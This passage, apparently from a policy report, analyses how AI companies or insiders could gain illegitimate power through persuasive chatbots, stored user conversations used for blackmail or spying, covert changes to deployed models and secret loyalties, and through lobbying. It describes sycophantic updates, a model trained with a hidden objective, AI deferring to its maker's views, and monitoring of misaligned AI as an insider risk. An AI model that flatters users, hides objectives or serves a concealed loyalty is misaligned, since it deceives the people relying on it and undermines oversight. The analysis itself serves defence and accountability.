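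More powerful models might be more persuasive. Across the models in the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. How a company trains a model after its initial training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. These gains could make persuasive conversations more effective, but they don't give people a reason to start those conversations.

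Amodei also points to people who have fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while using them. These cases show that a chatbot can powerfully affect some people. But those users generally chose to come back for hours of intense conversation, which usually followed their own interests. Getting the same devotion from millions of people for a political programme they hadn't asked about would be a different task.

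No experiment has followed people for years, or tested a chatbot that most of them rely on for work, friendship and news, so his prediction could still come true. Longer field experiments would be a good way to test it. The danger looks greater if a government slants the chatbot. Users of a company's chatbot can switch to a rival's, but a government can ban competing chatbots and arrest people who complain about the slant. A country that permits only one chatbot would therefore be the first place to look for brainwashing.

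### Elections and unlawful rule

Tilting an election is a limited kind of power grab. It gives a preferred candidate legal authority over soldiers and officials, which an AI company cannot get by itself. But that authority belongs to the candidate, who may not return the favor to the company insider who tilted the election, and who may lose the next one.

These experiments measured people's views on policies and candidates, their voting intentions and, in one case, small donations to charity. None measured whether a chatbot could persuade people to tolerate unlawful rule, or at least not to resist it, which an AI company would have to do if it helped a president cancel an election. A chatbot that shifts someone's view of a tax proposal by 10 points might still fail to persuade them to give up the right to vote.

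However, a ruler may only need to keep opponents from acting, without changing their minds. Many people who oppose an unlawful government stay at home because they expect everyone else to. A chatbot could encourage this by telling users that protests are small, that the courts have approved the change, or that the matter is already settled. The chatbot would be choosing which facts to present rather than arguing. The effect would need to last only a few days, so its fading would matter much less than in an election campaign.

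People would also have to ask the chatbot what was going on. Zu studied Americans' conversations with AI around the time the Associated Press declared the winner of the 2024 presidential election. The announcement didn't substantially increase how often they talked about politics, although their political conversations became more opinionated and emotional. People might ask more during a coup, but they would also have television, phone calls and other companies' chatbots. Those nearby could see a crowd for themselves, so a false report that the streets were empty would work best on people who lived far away.

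## Stored conversations as intelligence and leverage

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a colleague, and the companies store most of these conversations. An insider could search them for ways to pressure a minister, or to learn what the opposition was planning, without having to change anyone's mind, while a rogue group outside the company would have to steal them first.

### What the companies keep

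Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects what users type, the files, images and recordings they upload, and data from other services they connect to ChatGPT. It also collects users' names, dates of birth, contact details, payment information and approximate location, or precise location if they share it. Users who connect their phone's address book also give OpenAI the details of people who have never used ChatGPT. If memory is switched on, ChatGPT carries details from one chat to the next, so the stored data may include a short profile of the user.

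Retention depends on the type of account. The table compares the two companies' rules, including those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Account | How long the company keeps chats | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Depends on the user's setting |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes them, or for a period the employer sets (at least 90 days) | Not by default |
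| OpenAI's API, for businesses that build on its models | 30 days, or not at all with zero retention | Not by default |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Depends on the user's setting; if it is on, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years |
| Claude's API, newest models | 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption | Not without permission |

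There are exceptions for legal demands and safety. If Anthropic's systems flag a consumer chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It can also train on flagged chats even when the user has opted out of training, under a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Flagged chats are probably more likely than most to embarrass the users who wrote them, so some of the most damaging records may be kept the longest.

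Government agencies generally use AI services under business terms or their own contracts. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Gov so that US agencies could run it in their own Microsoft cloud, and Anthropic excluded its government service from the 2025 change that introduced five-year retention of conversations. But a minister who uses a personal account to ask about a divorce is covered by ordinary consumer terms.

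### From archive to leverage

To use the archive against someone, an insider has to find that person's records, search them, recognise something useful and act on it.

A company can often find a particular person's records easily, because paying customers give it a name and a card number. Removing the names doesn't always prevent identification. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. The New York Times identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Conversations usually contain more personal detail than searches.

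A model makes the search cheap if the insider already knows whose records to read. Portugal's parliament has 230 members. If each has had 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a model costs $5 per million tokens to run, reading everything would cost $1,150. Reading as much for each of a billion users would cost $5 billion, which nobody could hide, though a keyword search could first narrow down the records. Large reviews are expensive in practice too. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to check 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

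Knowing what a conversation means is harder. Someone who asks how to hide money from a spouse may be a novelist or a divorce lawyer. Suppose one user in 1,000 has really confessed to a crime, and a model catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. About ten in eleven people it flags would be innocent. People could check the flagged chats by hand, but any of them might tell others what they were doing.

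Using a secret can also reveal its source. If a blackmailer mentions something a minister has told only to a chatbot, the minister will suspect the company that runs it. A careful insider would therefore look for another source for the same facts before using them, which takes time and may fail.

### Blackmail, rivals' plans and public mood

Blackmail is the most obvious use of the archive, but it is unreliable. In 1964 the FBI, which had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, sent him a recording and an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. King carried on campaigning. Threatening more people also raises the risk of exposure. If an insider blackmails ten legislators, and each has a 20% chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them does is about 11%. Blackmail is therefore more useful to a plot that needs one particular official than to a plot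 that needs a parliamentary majority.

Spying on rivals' plans is safer for the insider, because the victims may never find out. An insider might learn that a ministry is drafting an order to seize the company, or that a director has asked how to dismiss the chief executive. Official documents are more likely to be in well-protected business or government accounts, but people also use personal accounts for work.

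The company's own employees may be the easiest to watch. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can access its users' chats, and an AI company presumably administers its staff's work accounts. A chief executive could use that access to find out which engineers had doubts before any of them refused an order or spoke to a journalist. Staff who know this might keep their doubts off the company's systems, but that would make it harder for them to organise.

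Removing names from stored conversations does not prevent their use to gauge public opinion. Companies already analyze chats in bulk for ordinary reasons, as Anthropic did when it measured how often Americans asked Claude about elections. In normal times, this probably adds little to opinion polls, since few conversations concern politics. It could be much more useful during a coup, when the plotters need to know within hours whether people in a city are planning to protest.

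### Courts, police and advertisers

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including those users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not Enterprise customers or businesses with zero-retention agreements. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but in October OpenAI still held some chats from the previous months, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

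The newspaper also asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which gives the company's side of the dispute. The demand later fell to 20 million, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant conversations instead. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein rejected that proposal and upheld the order for all 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

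OpenAI complied after removing or masking private details, and limited what the newspaper could copy or print. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The court protected users' privacy fairly carefully, but the case showed that a company can stop deleting chats without anything changing in the app. An insider could do the same without a court order. The order did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve.

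Police can ask an AI company for one person's records, and a few prompts the person has described can be a starting point for finding the account. In 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify a user from particular prompts. A suspect in a child abuse investigation had described the prompts, which were harmless, to an undercover agent. Investigators identified him by other means.

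OpenAI's privacy policy also allows the company to give data to governments without a legal demand, within the law, if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms. This provision helps the company report a dangerous user, but an insider allied with a head of government could misuse it to pass on an opponent's chats.

OpenAI's automated systems already search past chats for personal interests to choose ads for users of the Free and Go plans who have personalised ads switched on. Advertisers get only aggregate reports. The company gives marketing partners some cookie and device identifiers, but a spokesperson said that it does not share conversations with advertisers, according to The Keyword. Software that can identify people who are thinking of buying a car could probably also identify people who are worried about a gambling debt, although an insider would have to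 change what it searches for and get access to the individual results.

### The Copenhagen dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude.

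Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account and called the two results "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He explained in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) that he had also connected Claude to his Google Drive project files and Slack messages. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not tell whether Claude had drawn on it.

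Anthropic denied both of the ways this could have happened. Bot Mutiny reports that the company said Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team could not access them. Anthropic's consumer policy allows training on some users' chats, so the first denial may refer only to the model that ran the search. Independent discovery is quite plausible, since the main enzyme was already known and another biologist, Seth Shipman, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems.

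Nobody has shown that anyone at Anthropic read Mestre's chats. But he can't inspect Anthropic's records, and Anthropic can't easily prove to him that nobody looked. An independent examiner could check the access logs for his account and the records of what went into training. Mestre decided to stop using Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). A politician who suspected a company of reading their chats would be in much the same position and could protect only future conversations.

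### Insiders at Twitter and ByteDance

US prosecutors accused Ali Alzabarah, an engineer at Twitter, of working for Saudi Arabia and looking up private data from more than 6,000 accounts over about six months in 2015, including those of critics of the Saudi government. His job was to keep the site running, which did not require him to see such data. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after managers confronted him. A jury later convicted a former colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent.

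The case at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, involved people with more authority. In 2022 employees obtained the IP addresses of journalists who had written about the company, hoping to learn whether the journalists had been near staff suspected of leaking. They did not find the leakers. Some of the employees involved worked in internal audit, the department meant to investigate misconduct. ByteDance dismissed four employees after an inquiry.

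Neither group had anything as revealing as months of someone's conversations with a chatbot, but in both cases the insiders already had access to the data they misused.

### What would stop an engineer or a chief executive

| Safeguard | Against an engineer | Against a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Strong, if somebody checks them | Weak, unless an outsider checks them |
| Approval by two people | Strong, unless they collude | Weak, if the executive can replace both |
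| Deletion | Complete for chats that are really gone | The same, but the executive can order staff to stop deleting |
| Encryption with the company's keys | Good, unless the engineer can use the keys | Weak |
| Encryption with the customer's keys | Strong | Fairly strong |
| Zero retention | Strong | Fairly strong |

Anthropic has published some of its controls on access to stored chats from business customers that previously had zero retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no staff can read these chats by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when safety systems flag something, and cannot alter the log of each visit. These controls would have made Alzabarah's six months of browsing much harder. But a chief executive could appoint the reviewers, widen the definition of a safety problem or tell whoever reads the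 log that a search is authorised. Eligible customers can also get logs of access to their chats, which is a better safeguard because the chief executive can't dismiss the customer.

Zero retention, which deletes everything immediately, would protect customers from Anthropic's insiders but make it harder for Anthropic to catch dangerous customers. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Espionage, for example, can be spread over several accounts so that each message looks innocent.

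Both companies are trying to avoid this choice by letting businesses keep the records themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing monitoring data in the customer's cloud, under the customer's keys, and sending automated warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that the company is testing. It reports the type of suspected misuse to OpenAI's staff without showing them the conversation, although they can review images flagged as possible child abuse.

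These arrangements would stop a chief executive from opening an old file. They can't rule out secret recording, because a model normally has to process readable text to answer it. The executive would need engineers to change the software so that it copied conversations as they arrived, and would have to hide the change from colleagues and security staff. The altered software would capture only new conversations, so plotters who needed years of someone's history would have to record for years first.

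Consumers don't get these protections. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 business customers, and its discussions included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A member of parliament with a personal account can delete chats, use a temporary or incognito mode and stop their chats from being used for training, but these options don't give them the encryption keys or show them who has read their conversations.

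## Control over updates to deployed models

A bank that keeps its chat records under its own encryption keys still relies on a model that another company trained and can often change. An insider at that company could make the bank's model worse, slant its answers or switch it off without touching the bank's systems, while a rogue group would have to break in first.

### Five ways to change a model

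Replacing the weights is the slowest way to change a deployed model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update needed new training, automated tests, hands-on checks by staff and a trial on a small number of users.

Changing the system prompt is much quicker, because it only requires editing text. A company can also send requests to a different model without changing any of its models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, software decided which model should answer each request. The software failed for part of a day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was.

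Much of a product's behaviour comes from the software around the model. Tools let the model search the web or run code, filters block some requests, and settings control how long the model reasons. A customer may get a version whose limits don't suit its needs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

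Finally, the company can withdraw the service. In June 2025 the head of Windsurf, which makes coding software, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf had to look for capacity at other companies that host the models.

### Which changes reach which customers

| Customer | New weights | New system prompt | Different model | New tools or filters | Withdrawal |
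|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer using an app | Yes, automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business that has fixed its version | Only when it moves to a new version | No, it writes its own | Not if the supplier keeps its word | Sometimes | Yes, usually with notice |
| Customer of a cloud company such as Amazon | When the cloud company offers them and the customer accepts | No | Not if the cloud company keeps its word | Sometimes, often from the cloud company | Yes, by either company |
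| Classified government network | Only after tests and approval | No | No | No | Not for the copy it already has |

A business that stays on a fixed version of a model has to trust the supplier to run that version, since it can't inspect the supplier's servers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend regularly comparing a digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved one. This would reveal whether the supplier had swapped the model, but not whether the approved model was honest.

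The classified copy is the best protected against changes by its developer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, treats it as undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts either. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update models on Pentagon systems without consent, but said an audit was under way.

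In a parallel case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked in its *No. 26-1049 Order* whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them. Anthropic can affect them before delivery because it trains them. An insider who wanted to tamper with a classified copy would have to do so before the copy was tested, and couldn't correct a mistake afterwards. But the Pentagon has to replace its copy eventually to avoid falling behind, and each replacement gives an insider another chance to tamper.

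### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok then began making unprompted remarks about "white genocide", which continued for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, first documented the remarks, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

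xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review of prompt changes. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. But it didn't say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. If xAI's account is right, an employee without permission could change what a widely used chatbot said about politics.

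Grok's answers were little help in finding the cause. SpaceDaily reported that one user got a reply that Grok's creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, while CNBC got a denial that xAI had programmed it to promote the idea. A model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so investigators need the company's records.

Publishing a model's prompts exposes only some changes to the model. In February 2025, someone at xAI added an instruction that stopped Grok from using sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. But in tests that April, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggests xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training.

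The July failure apparently began as an accident. Late on 7 July, a change elsewhere in the software brought back some old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the responses the next morning and disabled the bot after the instructions had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

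Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. This makes it hard for xAI, or an insider acting secretly, to control what a chatbot says. An instruction to favour one politician might also make the chatbot praise him in unrelated answers, such as recipes, which would reveal the bias to users.

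### The update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version agreed with users too readily, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. Together the changes seem to have weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

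The automated tests looked good, and the users in the small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Users in the trial preferred OpenAI's update, which suggests that users may not notice when an update is bad. A chatbot deliberately made more manipulative might also get good reviews. OpenAI didn't announce the changes in advance because it expected them to be subtle. It has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when its metrics are good.

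### Seven weeks of Claude Code

In early March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes: a setting that made the model reason less, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of its answers.

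The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company found the effect of the new prompt line only by removing lines one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Businesses that used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

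| Change | What gave it away | Time in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's South Africa instruction (May 2025) | Users and reporters | A few hours |
| Grok's revived instructions (July 2025) | Offensive public posts | 16 hours |
| Claude Code's length limit (April 2026) | Wider tests | 4 days |
| GPT-4o's flattery (April 2025) | Early use and feedback | About 5 days |
| Claude Code's memory bug (March 2026) | User reports | 15 days |
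| Claude Code's reduced reasoning (March 2026) | User complaints | 34 days |

The last row is partly a dispute about a setting, since Anthropic had told users about it. The offensive changes disappeared within a day, but mundane ones lasted up to a month, even though programmers use Claude Code all day and can see when their code doesn't work. Nobody appears to have tried to hide any of the Claude Code changes. A small, deliberate change to a product that people check less carefully could last much longer.

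### What makes a loyalty secret

An AI system's service to a person or group is a secret loyalty only if it is deliberate and concealed from the people who rely on the system. Several ordinary things can look similar from the outside.

| | Deliberate | Hidden from users | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | Yes | Yes | A ministry's AI adviser that favours its maker's founder |
| Open editorial policy | Yes | No | A chatbot that a party advertises as its own |
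| A company's rules | Yes | No | A contract that forbids mass surveillance |
| Accidental bias | No | Often, but nobody planned it | A model that happens to prefer its maker's views |

Grok 4 had an accidental bias of this kind in July 2025. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it tried to match the company's. xAI published a prompt change that told Grok to rely on its own analysis. If someone had trained Grok to do this without disclosing it, the same answers would have been evidence of a secret loyalty.

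Companies are entitled to set rules for their products, and customers can refuse them. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations such as news networks, and that autonomous AI could remove it completely. Disclosing the rules settles many of these unclear cases, because people can then read and dispute them.

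The February instruction at xAI is harder to classify. It was deliberate and at first hidden, and it protected two named people. But it was a line of text that any colleague with access could find and delete. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that persistently scheme on someone's behalf across many situations. They thought models in early 2026 lacked the intelligence and awareness of their circumstances to do this, but might soon gain both.

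### Looking for hidden behaviour

Broad political bias is the easiest kind to find, since repeated questions can expose it. Deciding what counts as neutral is harder, which is why Banerjee and Aarne are wary of asking a government to judge. They conclude that questioning a model from outside is unlikely to uncover misbehaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances, and that auditors who can examine the model's internal workings often do better.

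A 2025 exercise by Anthropic researchers supports this. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it for worrying behaviour. Three teams, all with access to the weights and training data, worked out the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. However, the objective was to please the systems that score a model's answers in training, rather than to be loyal to a person, and the teams knew to look for something.

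Auditors with access to the training data may still miss tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe recent research in which an AI reviewer couldn't pick out the tampered data even when told what the tampering was meant to do. They consider all the main detection methods underdeveloped. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training code as well as the model and its data, but adds that finding a secret loyalty could be very difficult if the company's technology is far ahead of the auditors'.

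An organisation can also use a model without fully trusting it, by logging what the model does, limiting it to narrow tasks, and requiring a person to approve anything important. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should monitor AI models continuously, much as it monitors staff with access to secrets, because approving a model once isn't enough. They mainly worry about models that act against everyone's wishes, but the same monitoring could catch one that serves its developer. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, already has more than 1.3 million users, so people can't read all the logs.

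Another safeguard is to buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. Forethought favours this, as do Banerjee and Aarne. It works best if no single person can influence all the developers.

As with stored chats, many of these checks are more likely to stop an engineer than a chief executive, so a customer needs at least one check that the supplier's executives don't control.

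### A hospital, a bank and a ministry

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a ministry all depend on one supplier.

The hospital uses an automatically updated product to write 1,000 discharge summaries a day, which tell patients' own doctors about the hospital stay. About 2% contain a serious mistake, and an update raises this to 3%. If staff check every summary, they will find about 30 mistakes a day instead of 20, and should notice the increase within a few days. If they check only 50 a day, they will find one or two either way, and will need more than two weeks to be reasonably sure that anything has changed.

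Doctors can start writing summaries themselves again the same day, though that would leave them less time for patients. Connecting another company's model to the patient records and testing it would probably take months.

The bank has fixed the model version it uses, and each night its staff run 1,000 saved questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. This test would almost certainly detect a change that affects 1% of answers. A change that affects one customer in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of showing up, so the bank would probably miss it unless that customer complained. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks to prepare exit plans for critical technology suppliers. A bank that keeps a second model ready might switch within hours.

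Switching models can't undo work that the old model has already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a sabotaged coding model that nobody detects for nine months. By then it has written so much software that companies can't tell which parts are safe, and they have to rebuild much of it.

The ministry uses its model to brief officials. A slanted briefing is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis because it may contain no errors, only a poor choice of facts. An official who knows the subject might catch the slant, and checking the briefing with a second model given the same papers might also reveal it.

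In 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show that the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day and that the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using the company's products.

These figures measure how fast an agency can stop using a model, which is easier than replacing it. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a person close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. Getting security approval and adapting the software built around the model take much longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.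 OpenAI agreed within hours to supply a replacement, but the Pentagon had mostly been using Claude like a chatbot. A ministry that let AI agents process its benefit payments would find it much harder to switch models.

Switching to another AI supplier would be harder if all of a company's customers left at once. One bank can switch quite easily, but the remaining companies might not have enough chips to serve thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries.

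### Disruption and rule

A supplier that withdraws its model can harm a customer only until the customer replaces it. Suppose a ministry loses $2 million for each day without the model. If replacing it takes 180 days, the ministry loses $360 million. If the ministry has kept a second supplier ready and can switch in seven days, it loses $14 million, about 96% less. Threatening to withdraw the model would also frighten the supplier's other customers.

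Even a very damaging threat is a poor way to govern. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to much of the city's computer network. Nobody else could administer it, but Childs couldn't use the passwords to set taxes or command the police. The police arrested him, and after more than a week in jail he gave the passwords to the mayor. A jury later convicted him.

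By disrupting government work, an AI supplier could do far more harm than Childs did and might be able to force a government to drop a lawsuit or a new regulation. To rule, though, the supplier would need people or machines to keep carrying out its orders, including people who don't want to. Shutting down a tax office's model can stop the office from collecting taxes, but that doesn't give the supplier the money or control over the staff.

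A secret loyalty could come closer to giving someone control of the state, because the tax office would keep working while its AI favoured that person. How much they gained would depend on how much the AI decided. Officials could correct an AI that only drafted letters, but if it chose whom to investigate and moved the money itself, the person it served would hold some of the state's power without any official having agreed to obey them. They could lose that power once an auditor found the loyalty and the tax office switched the model off, provided the office still had staff who could do the work.

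## Government contracts, lobbying and campaign money

A company can legally influence a ministry by hiring lobbyists, paying for election campaigns and selling to the government, without tampering with the ministry's model. A rogue group could do little of this, since lobbyists have to name their clients and governments usually check who they are buying from.

### Lobbyists and super PACs

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Anthropic nearly tripled its first-half spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*,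 a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. The increase continued in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in six months as it received in revenue every half-hour in the third quarter.

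The amounts spent on campaigns are much larger. Most of this money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

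| Money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Donations by AI companies, executives and investors | Over $180 million | Gifts to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, up to September 2026 |
| Spending by AI super PACs | $79 million | 68 House and Senate seats |
| Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | $250 million | The whole 2026 campaign |

The totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The first comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money. The third comes from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). None of the totals measures what campaigns spent on AI-made advertisements. A candidate who uses AI to make an attack ad is a customer of the technology and may not care about AI regulation.

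White's *Election results* reports that AI and cryptocurrency donors achieved their goal in 80 of 88 seats in the primaries. But only 72% of their money was on the winning side, so they must have spent more per seat where they failed. The high success rate also doesn't show that the spending worked, because donors who mostly back favourites will usually win whatever they spend. In November, most of the money spent on competitive races backed losers.

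The biggest fight between the two networks was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham also lost, and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

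### What political money buys

A company can try to influence officials by gaining access to them, giving them information they lack, threatening their re-election, or making them dependent on its products. Researchers have studied access and elections most.

The best evidence on whether donors get more access to Congress is an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that when a senator leaves office, the revenue of lobbyists who used to work for that senator falls by about a quarter, which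 suggests that they too are selling access.

Donors who get a meeting don't necessarily get a vote, though. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's wishes. For AI, it matters that these studies predate super PACs and can't detect bills that legislators were too frightened to introduce. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that punishing lawmakers who promote state AI rules was part of the super PACs' purpose. Bores's defeat may have discouraged other legislators from promoting such rules, even if the $8.1 million didn't cause it.

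Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues for a 2009 book and found that the richer side had no reliable advantage. Policy hardly changed on most issues, which helps a company that wants to stay unregulated.

Lobbying may still make sense for companies. Suppose a law would cost a company $1 billion, and $5 million of lobbying makes it one percentage point less likely to pass. The company saves $10 million on average, twice what it spent. Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy lobbying found very small effects on whether policies passed but an average return of more than 130%. A one-point change in the odds is much less useful to someone planning a power grab, who needs particular officials to do what they want at a particular time.

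### A veto and a 99–1 vote

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom had his own reasons for the veto, including California's dependence on the industry. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety procedures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

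Several large technology companies and investors wanted Congress to block state AI laws for up to ten years. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

Leading the Future launched the next month with about $100 million. In December 2025, President Trump gave the measure's supporters part of what they wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't repeal those laws, but the industry still got more from a sympathetic president than it had from the Senate.

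### What the government buys

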